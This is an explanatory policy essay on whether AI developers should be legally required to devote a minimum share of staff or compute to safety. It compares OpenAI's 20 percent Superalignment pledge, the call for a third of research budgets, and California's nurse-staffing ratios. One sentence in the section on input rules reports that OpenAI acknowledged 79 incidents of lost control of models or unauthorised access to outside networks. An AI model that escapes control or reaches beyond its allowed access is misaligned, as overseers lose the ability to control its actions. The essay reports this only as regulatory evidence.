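# Should regulators require AI developers to devote a minimum share of staff or computing power to safety?

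## What a minimum safety input is and how a firm can meet one

An AI developer trains large AI models and sells access to them. It divides its staff and its compute (the processing power that trains, tests and runs models, usually counted in chip-hours) among several uses. Capability research makes models more powerful. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm or easier to oversee. External inference is the running of finished models for customers. Some researchers and campaigners want an input mandate, a law that would set the minimum resources a firm must devote to safety, rather than the result it must reach.

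No law known to be in force requires AI developers to devote a minimum share of staff or computing power to safety. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A Californian bill of 7 December 2026 would let a state office require a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, but the legislature has yet to consider it. Evidence on how input mandates work therefore has to come from other industries, mainly healthcare, where governments have set minimum nurse numbers and minimum spending shares for decades.

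### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

The usual argument for a safety rule is that developers bear only part of the harm they could cause. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on tests that would avert $50 million of expected damage, of which it would bear only $4 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. The tests are worth five times their cost to society, but the company would lose $6 million by running them, so it will skip them if it considers only its own finances.

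Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of how regulators choose among types of rule, also start from the premise that private firms tend to underproduce social goods. They note that firms usually still have some reason to provide them. A food processor has an incentive to keep food clean because customers leave a company that makes them ill, and liability law adds to that incentive, though sometimes too weakly. They add that a less obvious cause of underspending is that managers can miss measures that would pay for themselves, because searching for them costs more than the company expects to gain.

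Competition makes this worse. A developer that holds a model back for two months of extra testing loses customers to rivals that do not. Each company might prefer that they all hold back, since none would then lose customers to another, and still refuse to do so alone. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on why companies neglect basic precautions: "Nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind." Adler was speaking in support of the Californian bill, so this is an advocate's testimony, not a measurement of how much safety work competition has displaced. If he is right, a legal minimum would help most if it covered every serious competitor, because developers that complied would not lose customers to exempt rivals.

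A developer may well devote too little to safety, but the argument doesn't show why the minimum should be 20 percent rather than 5 or 50. It also supports regulation in general. Stricter liability or compulsory testing would address the same problem, so regulating inputs in particular needs further justification.

### Rules on inputs, procedures and results

Medicine has long had terms for this choice. Donabedian (2005), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (first published in 1966), described three things an assessor can examine to judge care. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery or survival. Process is what the doctor does, from taking the history to justifying the treatment. Structure is the setting and means of care, including buildings, equipment, money, staff qualifications and how the institution organises its staff. The American health agency AHRQ still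 sorts its measures this way, and its *Types of Health Care Quality Measures* lists the ratio of providers to patients under structure. A law on nurse numbers therefore regulates structure, as does a law on safety staff at an AI developer.

| What the rule fixes | Donabedian's term | Example in a hospital | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Structure | One nurse per five patients | 20 percent of staff on safety research |
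| Procedures | Process | A checklist before every operation | Tests for dangerous abilities before every release |
| Results | Outcome | A maximum death rate after surgery | A maximum rate at which a model gives help with weapons |

Coglianese and Lazer classify regulations slightly differently, by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules set the result and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules govern planning by requiring the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and usually keep records for inspectors. Under a management-based rule that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each meat plant identifies the points at which it can control contamination, sets its own limit for each and decides how often to check.

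This scheme has no separate category for input mandates. The closest is technology-based regulation, because the regulator picks the means. But an input mandate is looser than most technology rules, since it fixes how much staff or computing power a firm devotes to safety and places few limits on how the firm uses them.

Where a regulator can measure results cheaply, Coglianese and Lazer favour rules on results, which let each firm find its own least costly way to comply. Regulators turn to inputs mainly when results are rare, late or hard to observe. In medicine, Donabedian notes, an outcome may take decades to appear, many things besides care affect it, and a bad outcome does not reveal where the fault lay. A disaster caused by AI would raise all of these problems, and no regulator wants to wait for enough disasters to calculate a rate. Lesser failures are easier to count. Focal News' *California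 Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents of lost control of models or access to outside networks, in addition to breaches over which California has sued the company. But punishing firms according to such counts would also give them a reason to look less hard for incidents.

Rules that require specific results have other weaknesses. A firm can pass the test without achieving the rule's purpose, or achieve the purpose but cause another problem. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes how American regulators required child-resistant medicine containers, and manufacturers made ones that adults also struggled to open.

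Whether an input rule works depends on how closely the input is linked to the result. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into it, without a detector on the chimney, because the link is almost perfect. Staffing is less closely linked to safety. Donabedian writes that the major limitation of structural measures such as staffing is that, although they are concrete and easy to obtain, their relationship to process and outcome is often not well established.

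AI raises a more specific objection. Coglianese and Lazer think prescribed means are suitable where firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, which is roughly true of hospital wards but not of AI developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how quickly a technical threshold can become outdated. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but still beat many of the largest models at mathematics and coding. When results are hard to measure and the technology keeps changing, Coglianese and Lazer's framework supports management-based rules, which require procedures rather than a fixed amount of any input.

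That conclusion is less secure than it looks. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, one of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, requires firms to write plans for using less of them but not to carry out those plans. Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms will probably not implement costly plans unless the regulator finds some way to make them take the public goal seriously. A minimum input is one possible way, because it requires the firm to commit staff or computing power to the plan. It may also stay relevant longer than a technical threshold, since it does not tie the firm to any one method. But it gives firms less incentive to economise, because a developer that learned to run the same safety tests on half the compute would still have to devote the full amount to safety.

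### Workload ratios and share rules

Input mandates come in two forms. A workload ratio requires a set amount of safety staff or effort for each unit of work that creates risk. For example, a hospital that must have one nurse per five patients needs two more nurses when ten more patients arrive, regardless of how many other staff it employs. A share rule requires a firm to devote a set fraction of its total staff, spending or compute to safety. Most AI proposals are share rules. In a typical example, ptd (2026) proposes a percentage of compute in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

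A share rule and a workload ratio give different results when a firm's risky work grows faster than its payroll. A developer with 200 safety staff among 1,000 employees satisfies a 20 percent share rule. If it triples its training compute and hires nobody, it still satisfies the rule, though each safety worker has three times as much to oversee. A workload ratio of one safety worker per fixed amount of training compute that required 200 safety staff before the increase would now require 600. This is a serious argument for workload ratios in rules meant to keep pace with risk.

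A safety staffing ratio needs a unit to measure against. Hospitals can use patients, even though some are far sicker than others. An AI developer's risk might grow with the chip-hours it spends on training, the number of models it releases or the number of AI agents it runs internally, and nobody has shown which of these the ratio should use. A share rule avoids this problem by dividing by the firm's size, which is easier to measure but less closely related to danger.

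Either form can set a floor (a required minimum) or a cap (a permitted maximum). A floor binds when the firm would otherwise have provided less. A 20 percent floor binds a developer that would have chosen 10 percent but doesn't affect one that would have chosen 30 percent, so developers can all comply with a rule that has no effect.

A floor on safety would be equivalent to a cap on capability research only if a developer used its compute for just those two things. Suppose a developer gives 10 percent of its compute to safety, 50 percent to capability research and 40 percent to external inference, which means running models for customers. If a regulator sets a 25 percent floor on safety, the developer can take the extra 15 points from external inference and leave capability research at 50 percent. A 30 percent cap on capability research would free 20 points, but the developer can move them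 all to external inference and leave safety at 10 percent.

### Three ways to reach 20 percent

Share rules have another weakness. Suppose a firm has 100 safety staff among 1,000 employees, and a new law requires 20 percent of staff to work on safety.

A firm with 100 safety staff out of 1,000 can meet a 20 percent minimum by hiring 125 more safety staff, which brings it to 225 out of 1,125. The number of hires, *h*, solves (100 + *h*) / (1,000 + *h*) = 0.20. Hiring only 100 would fall short because each new hire also increases the total staff.

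The firm can relabel 100 of its other employees, perhaps security engineers or people who train the model to follow instructions, as safety staff. It then reports 200 safety staff among its 1,000 employees, although everyone does the same job as before.

Or the firm can move 500 of its other employees to a separate company, which may have the same owners and building. That leaves 100 safety staff in a company of 500.

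Each route yields exactly 20 percent, but only hiring adds any safety work. A regulator who receives only the percentage cannot tell which route the firm took. Headcounts can mislead too. If the firm moved 100 capability researchers to safety research, it would double its safety work and report 200 safety staff out of 1,000, the same figures that relabelling produces. To distinguish a transfer from relabelling, someone would have to check what work those 100 people do.

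Hiring can also improve safety less than regulators expect. The firm might recruit 125 inexperienced people at low salaries, or pay for them by cutting the existing safety team's compute, which a staffing rule does not count. This is called substitution, where a firm meets a rule on one input by using cheaper workers or by cutting another input that the rule does not cover. Relabelling, by contrast, only changes how the firm classifies work it was already doing.

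LawAI, a research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a measurable stand-in for its purpose and the stand-in stops serving that purpose. For example, in a 1967 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which the treaty did not forbid. Moving staff to a separate company gets around a minimum safety share in the same way.

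Numerical rules can still be sensible. LawAI also points out that a 55-mile speed limit is a crude stand-in for safe driving but far easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely. Drafters can also close some loopholes in advance. If the law counted everyone employed by companies under common ownership, moving the 500 would achieve nothing unless the owners sold the new company. Relabelling is harder to stop because it exploits the definition of safety work.

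### Four questions to ask of any input mandate

The example suggests what to find out about a real rule, in a hospital or at an AI developer.

Regulators can judge whether a minimum raised firms' safety input by comparing those firms with similar ones that the rule did not cover. Compliance alone is not enough evidence, because firms may already have met the minimum before the rule, or their input may have been rising anyway.

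Hiring more nurses or safety researchers is a means to better outcomes, which Donabedian treats as the final test of the quality of care. Evidence about outcomes also tends to be the weakest, because so many other things affect them.

*What did firms substitute or relabel?* A firm can increase the input that the rule counts while cutting another that nobody counts, so answering this question requires data on more than the rule covers.

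Donabedian reports two medical findings that are reasons not to let an institution check itself. In one hospital, the pathologist had diagnosed an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65 percent of the tissue samples from a common procedure, while an outside researcher put the true figure at 5 to 8 percent. In a study of community hospitals, researchers asked people, many of them hospital staff, about the quality of medical care. They rated it "very good" or better in 89 percent of their answers and almost never called it poor.

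## OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge and the call for a third of research budgets

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of a certain amount of computing power to research on controlling future AI systems. A few months later, a group of researchers called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Neither figure was legally binding, so neither is evidence of how firms respond to a mandate. But OpenAI's promise is close to a trial of a minimum-share rule, and most of the argument about it is over wording that lawmakers would also have to settle.

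### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made the promise when it announced its new Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. The team hoped to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at this research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to solve the rest of the problem.

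The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Press reports tended to omit that limit. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a share of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include everything the company would buy until 2027.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, quotes a source who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

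These readings differ greatly once total compute grows. In a hypothetical case, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of processing a year, and the company's total then doubled annually, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
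| 20% of all compute each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 compute each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 compute each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the July 2023 compute for three years, then 14% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |

The first reading gives safety 15 times as much compute as the last two, and only the words "to date" rule that reading out. The difference grows if compute grows faster. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a future developer whose compute doubles every six months. At that rate, the four-year total in the example would be 8,500 units, and giving safety 20 units every year would use less than 1 percent of it.

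If the plan was to build an automated researcher and then run it at scale, the team would have needed most of its compute near the end, which makes a late start easier to defend. But the team would also have needed enough compute at the beginning to find out whether the plan could work.

### What the team received

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which then had about 25 people, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below that level. Researchers could also apply for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's applications.

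The team still produced research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared for their jobs and others because they feared for their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike made part of the complaint publicly. After resigning, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

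The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. Five others said the trouble grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. Several sources described him as the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. If so, the team's share depended on one executive's influence, which is strong reason to doubt that an unenforced percentage protects anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized", though he added that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes.

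The New Yorker later reported, according to the newsletter Tech Brew, that the team had received around 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. The age of the hardware matters to any rule that counts chip-hours. If the old chips ran at a third of the speed of the company's average chip, 2 percent of chip-hours would deliver only about 0.7 percent of the processing. A developer could therefore meet a required share of chip-hours by giving its safety researchers its slowest machines.

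The New Yorker's figure also resembles the first three years of the back-loaded schedule Kahn's source described. If both percentages refer to OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, the company could have given the team too little compute and still been on course to keep its literal promise.

### OpenAI's account to senators

OpenAI denies breaking the pledge. In a 2024 reply to questions from US senators, it wrote that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it.

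In its original announcement, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but also expected many teams to contribute. It promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, without reserving it for one team. So the finding that one team received 1 to 2 percent doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its pledge.

The letter nevertheless describes a wider promise than the one OpenAI published. In 2023 OpenAI pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, which its announcement described as additional to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. "AI safety" could cover all of these. A company that had already spent a lot of compute on making its chatbot refuse dangerous requests could count that towards the wider promise without starting any new research or reclassifying any project.

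The period also changed, from four years to "a multi-year period," which has no end date. Four years from July 2023 ends in July 2027, so a developer that leaves most of the compute until last cannot miss its target before then.

A law could easily remove most of these ambiguities. It could require a share for safety of all the compute a developer uses each quarter, which would fit how OpenAI already drew up its budgets, and it could weight chips by their speed. Defining what counts as safety work is harder, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability.

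Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising to raise the company's safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". As Kahn describes their plans, they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. Both are safety work, and OpenAI may have been right about which was more useful. A minimum-share rule that did not distinguish between them would have let the company replace one with the other and report the same percentage.

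### A third of research budgets

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, proposed a larger figure with a group of co-authors in October 2023 and repeated it in the journal Science in 2024. According to Gan's summary of the 2024 version, they call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They addressed this appeal to large technology companies and public funders of research. They also asked governments for regulation, but did not present the one-third share as a legal requirement.

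They chose a third because they thought safety deserved funding comparable to that for capabilities, and at the time it received far less. They did not derive the figure from an estimate of how much risk a given amount of research would remove, so it is best read as a judgment about priorities. A third is also only loosely "comparable", since a developer can still spend two dollars on capabilities for each dollar on safety. An earlier suggestion of a one-to-one ratio would require half of any budget split between the two.

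"Safety and ethical use" covers more than OpenAI's pledge did. Research on bias or disinformation would plausibly count towards the one-third share, but OpenAI's announcement treated both as separate from the work it pledged to support. A developer could therefore report a higher share under Bengio and Hinton's definition than under OpenAI's for the same work.

The two figures are closer than they seem because they are shares of different totals. OpenAI's 20 percent was a share of compute for every purpose, including serving customers, whereas the third applies only to research and development. Gan collects estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put about 60 percent of its 2025 compute spending into research and development. A third of that is about 20 percent of all its compute spending. The estimates for OpenAI are about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025,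 so a third would have been about 25 percent of its total in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025.

That swing would matter if the one-third requirement became law. A developer would have to give safety a smaller share of its total compute when customers used more of it, even if the developer was growing fast and its models were becoming more dangerous. The 25 percent floor that campaigners proposed in 2026 is a share of compute. Research budgets also include salaries, data and equipment, so a developer could meet the one-third requirement largely by hiring people and still leave them short of chips.

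The cost of compliance depends on whether a developer shifts existing research money to safety or adds new money. A developer that spends $9 billion on research, including $450 million (5 percent) on safety, can reach a third by moving $2.55 billion from capability research to safety. If it refuses to cut capability research, it must add about $3.8 billion in safety spending, because new spending also raises the total. New hiring has the same effect under a staff share. Bengio and Hinton's formula allows either approach, but only the first slows the growth of capabilities.

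### A minimum share of staff

A legislature could instead require developers to assign a minimum share of employees to safety. Payrolls already record who works for a company, and headcounts are easier to explain to voters than chip-hours. A developer also cannot hire safety researchers in bulk the way it can buy chips.

The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that regulators should not count staff alone. Its 25 or so members would all have counted towards a staff quota even while managers were turning down their requests for chips. Under a compute quota alone, a developer could reserve a fifth of its compute for a team too small to use it well. To produce working research teams, a law would have to cover both staff and compute, or at least entitle safety researchers to compute in proportion to their numbers.

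A fast-growing company would find it hard to keep a fixed share of its staff on safety. According to Palazzolo, who covers AI companies for The Information, Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023 and around 3,000 in May 2026. Under a 20 percent minimum, it would have needed 60 safety staff at the start and 600 at the end, an average increase of about 19 a month. If it had kept its safety team at 60, the share would have fallen to 2 percent. It is doubtful that enough capable researchers exist to fill such a quota at every large developer at once, and a company that couldn't find them would be tempted to relabel existing employees as safety staff.

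A rough estimate of existing safety staff suggests that companies would have to expand their safety teams to meet a quota at this level. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated in March that the number of people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that meant 400 people and they all worked at Anthropic, they would make up about 13 percent of its staff. If they were spread across several companies, their share of the combined staff would be much lower.

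Olson calls her estimate rough, and it counts safety-oriented roles, so it can miss engineers who spend part of their time on safety. There may be many of them at a company that asks every product team to test its own models. Olson also says investment in these roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance in staffing if the larger sum includes chips, which cost far more than salaries. A fairer comparison would be between the salaries of safety and capability researchers, or between the compute used for each kind of work.

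### What developers spend now

Anthropic's attempt to sell shares to the public has produced better information about compute. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty doesn't set an amount for any of them.

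From the accounts in the filing, Gan calculates that paying customers used at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent and then 73 percent, went to research, model development, internal use and people who use Claude for free. Safety work is included in the rest, but the figures do not separate it from the training of stronger models. Gan's own model starts with a hypothetical developer that gives safety 5 percent of its compute, a figure that was not measured at any company.

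The filing also shows why a voluntary share would be under constant pressure. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, and notes that the company says demand has historically exceeded capacity. Safety work therefore competes with other uses for the same chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the document, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, a fifth of which would be about $160 billion.

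Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. He is interpreting a document written for investors, where a company has obvious reasons to sound profitable. Anthropic could spend more or less on safety than the document's tone suggests.

Companies can also be compared by their published research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measured the share of companies' blog posts that concerned safety, to test a common belief among safety researchers that Anthropic devotes more of its effort to safety than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It found a downward trend at Anthropic and attributes the company's reputation as the safety company mostly to work from around 2023. It suggests that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

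This is weak evidence about resources. As *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* acknowledges, the method counts every post equally, so a short product note weighs as much as a year's research by a large team. A company that starts writing more about its products can lower its measured safety share even if it doubles its safety staff. The measure also misses secret work, which may include some of the most useful safety research, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The author suggests counting research papers instead and weighting them by number of authors, which would bring the measure closer to effort.

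Competition limits what any of these companies will do alone. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the other steps in "Pacing the Frontier", a plan to slow development of the most advanced models, only if the whole industry does. A minimum safety share that applied to every large developer would meet that condition. Regulators would also need to know each developer's current share as a starting point, but the measures available in 2026 count job titles, blog posts and compute that is also used for other work.

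## California's nurse-to-patient ratios

In 2004 California became the first American state to require a minimum number of nurses per patient throughout its general hospitals. About half of the hospitals already had enough nurses to comply, so the law affected some far more than others. Researchers have used that difference to estimate its effects.

### How the state chose its numbers

*How do hospitals respond to input regulation?* (Raja, 2023) traces the law to a decade of campaigning by the California Nurses Association, the state's main nursing union. The union argued that low staffing was unsafe for patients, who were sicker on average than before. One bill failed in committee, voters rejected a ballot measure and a governor vetoed another bill before Assembly Bill 394 became law in October 1999.

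The original bill listed the ratios. Hospital lobbyists objected that staffing was "too complex to be made by formula", according to California Healthline's *Nurse Staffing*, and the legislature left the state's Department of Health Services to set them. California HealthCare Foundation's *Minimum Nurse Staffing Ratios in California Acute Care Hospitals* (2017) notes that the law also limited the tasks hospitals could give to unlicensed staff, which later made the ratios harder to evade.

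The department had little research to help it set exact ratios. In 1996 the Institute of Medicine, which advised Congress, had found too little evidence to support any specific ratio. The department held two years of hearings, at which two unions and the hospitals' association each proposed ratios. It then published a draft in January 2002 and the final ratios in July 2003. The final ratios probably reflected negotiation as much as scientific evidence.

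From January 2004, a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward could have at most six patients, and from 2005 at most five. The new law kept the limit of two patients per nurse that had applied in intensive care units since the 1970s. In 2008 the state tightened the ratios for three more types of unit. One was the step-down unit, for patients who need close monitoring but not necessarily life support. The California Department of Public Health's *AFL 07-26*, a letter to hospitals, announced that the limit there would fall from four patients per nurse to three.

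In 2006, before California last tightened its ratios, Aiken, Sloane and colleagues asked nurses in California and two states without ratios how many patients they had on their last shift. They reported the results in *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010).

| Type of unit | Californian limit (patients per nurse) | California average | New Jersey average | Pennsylvania average | Californian nurses within the limit |
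|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and surgical | 5 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Children's | 4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 85% |
| Intensive care | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 85% |
| Telemetry (heart monitoring) | 5 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 93% |
| Cancer | 5 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 90% |
| Psychiatric | 6 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 81% |
| Labour and delivery | 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 94% |

The limits apply at all times, including during meals and breaks. Under the California Department of Health Services' regulation, a nurse counts toward the ratio only while giving direct care, though managers with proven competence on the ward can stand in during breaks. A ward of 20 patients therefore needs four nurses at work and a fifth person to cover their breaks. SEIU 121RN's *Did you know that California law sets nurse to patient ratio requirements* (2018), a union notice to nurses, alleges that many hospitals routinely ignore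 the ratios during breaks.

Hospitals must also add staff when patients are sicker, under a plan that each hospital writes for itself. This is a management-based rule of the kind Coglianese and Lazer describe, and it predates the ratios. Raja cites evidence that it had not really constrained hospitals, partly because they set their own standards. California added a fixed minimum when the planning requirement seemed to achieve little.

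Late in 2004 the state tried to postpone the limit of five patients per nurse until 2008. Infection Control Today's *California State Health Director Announces Proposed Changes to Nurse-to-Patient Ratio Regulations* lists two other proposed changes. Emergency departments would get temporary leeway during a surge of patients, and "at all times" would mean any time when the nurse was on the unit and available. The California Nurses Association sued and won in 2005, so the limit stood.

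### How far staffing rose

Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, followed medical and surgical wards at 294 Californian hospitals. Half of the hospitals averaged more than five patients per nurse in 2000 to 2002. At the 53 with the heaviest workloads, the average fell from 7.1 patients per nurse to 4.7 in 2005 and 2006. At the 51 that began with four or fewer, it stayed at about 3.4. Staffing rose most where the law required it, which is good evidence that the minimum forced hospitals to change their staffing.

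Raja reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the change at hospitals the law affected with the change at hospitals it did not, a method called difference-in-differences. The study covered 212 hospitals. After adjusting for how sick patients were, it found that the law added 58 minutes of nursing per patient per day at the affected hospitals, an increase of 21 percent. Without that adjustment, the gain was 36 minutes. As a check, Raja ran the same comparison on intensive care units, whose ratio had not changed, and found no effect on most measures.

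To meet a minimum at all times, a hospital has to average more than the minimum. One nurse per five patients is 4.8 nursing hours per patient per day, but a hospital that averages 4.8 will fall short whenever it is busier than usual. Raja therefore counts hospitals as affected if they averaged less than one nurse per four patients. An AI rule that applied to each quarter's total compute would be much looser, because a developer could neglect safety work for weeks and make up the shortfall later in the quarter.

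Comparisons with other states also show that nurse staffing rose. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* (Mark et al., 2013) found that, with few exceptions, Californian hospitals increased staffing significantly more than hospitals in 12 states without such laws. A separate study covering 1997 to 2008, reported by Becker's ASC Review, estimated that the law added about half an hour of nursing per patient per day.

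It is less clear where the nurses came from. In *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013), the economist Munnich confirms from hospitals' accounts that ward ratios rose substantially. But in two national surveys Munnich found no effect on the total number of registered nurses in Californian hospitals or on the hours they worked. Raja notes that Munnich found evidence that hospitals reclassified nurse managers as clinical staff, which may partly explain the higher ratios. The reclassification helped the wards only if those managers began caring for patients.

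*Legislating Labor Demand in the Hospital Sector*, which used workforce data from every state, finds that California's ratio law raised wages and drew nurses to the state. Licensing records show that the state's nursing workforce grew quickly in the 2000s, mostly through new entrants. In 2000, a fifth of registered nursing posts in California were vacant. Between then and 2007, the state gained 26 nursing programmes, a 25 percent increase, and public universities received more money to train nurses. Hospitals also had more than four years between the law's passage and the first deadline. A quota for AI safety researchers would need similar investment in training and a similar lead time.

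### Whether patients did better

Most of the argument over the law's benefits concerns deaths. Several studies measure failure to rescue, the share of patients with a serious complication who then die, because an attentive nurse may notice a complication early enough to save the patient. Donaldson and colleagues (2005) instead studied falls and pressure ulcers (bedsores) on Californian wards, and Aiken and colleagues summarise that study's result.

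| Study | What it compared | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues | Hospitals with heavier and lighter nurse workloads within each of three states, 2006 | 444 hospitals, 1.1 million surgical patients | Each extra patient per nurse went with higher odds of death: 13% in California, 10% in New Jersey, 6% in Pennsylvania |
| Donaldson and colleagues | Wards before and after the ratios | Californian hospital wards | No detectable effect on falls or pressure ulcers |
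| Cook and colleagues | Change at hospitals the law forced to hire and at others, 2001–02 to 2005–06 | 294 Californian hospitals | No detectable effect on failure to rescue |
| Mark and colleagues | Change in California and in 12 other states, 2000–06 | Hospitals grouped by earlier staffing | Failure to rescue fell more at some Californian hospitals, infections rose more at some, sepsis and respiratory failure did not change significantly |
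| Raja | Change at hospitals below and above the minimum, up to 2008 | Heart attack patients at Californian hospitals | Stays 5% shorter, no significant change in readmissions or deaths |

About 1 percent of the surgical patients in Aiken and colleagues' study died, so odds 13 percent higher mean roughly 11 deaths per thousand patients instead of 10. The researchers use these correlations to estimate that, with California's average workload, New Jersey would have had 222 fewer deaths out of 1,598 and Pennsylvania 264 fewer out of 2,479. The study has no figures from before the law, so these projections don't show how many lives the law saved, though campaigners could easily read them that way. Researchers in Queensland later collected data from both before and after ratios began there. The raw surgical death rate was just under 1 percent in all three states, despite California's lighter workloads,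 but the states' patients may have differed.

Cook and colleagues object that hospitals with more nurses often have better equipment and management too, so a comparison at one point in time can overstate the benefit of nurses. It can also understate the benefit, because hospitals assign more nurses to the patients most likely to die. Aiken and colleagues adjusted for more than 130 characteristics of patients and for each hospital's size, technology and teaching role, but not for how well it was run. They accept that their study cannot establish causes.

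The law helps separate the effect of hiring nurses from that of other improvements, because it made some hospitals hire nurses whether or not they were improving in other ways. If nurses alone explained the lower death rates, those hospitals should have improved most, but Cook and colleagues' figures show the opposite.

| Patients per nurse, 2000–02 | Hospitals | Change in patients per nurse by 2005–06 | Failure to rescue, 2000–02 | Failure to rescue, 2005–06 |
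|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | −2.35 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | −1.16 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | −0.67 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | +0.01 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The rate of failure to rescue fell in every group of hospitals, but least in the group that added the most nurses. That group's rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, and a researcher who looked at no other hospitals might have credited the ratios.

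Cook and colleagues then used each hospital's distance from the required staffing level in 2000 to predict how much its staffing would change, and tested whether the predicted change was associated with fewer deaths. They estimated that one more patient per nurse changed failure to rescue by −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.52, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 1.0. When they had compared hospitals at one point in time, they had found a rise of 0.3 to 0.4 points. That is well inside this range, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit from having fewer patients per nurse.

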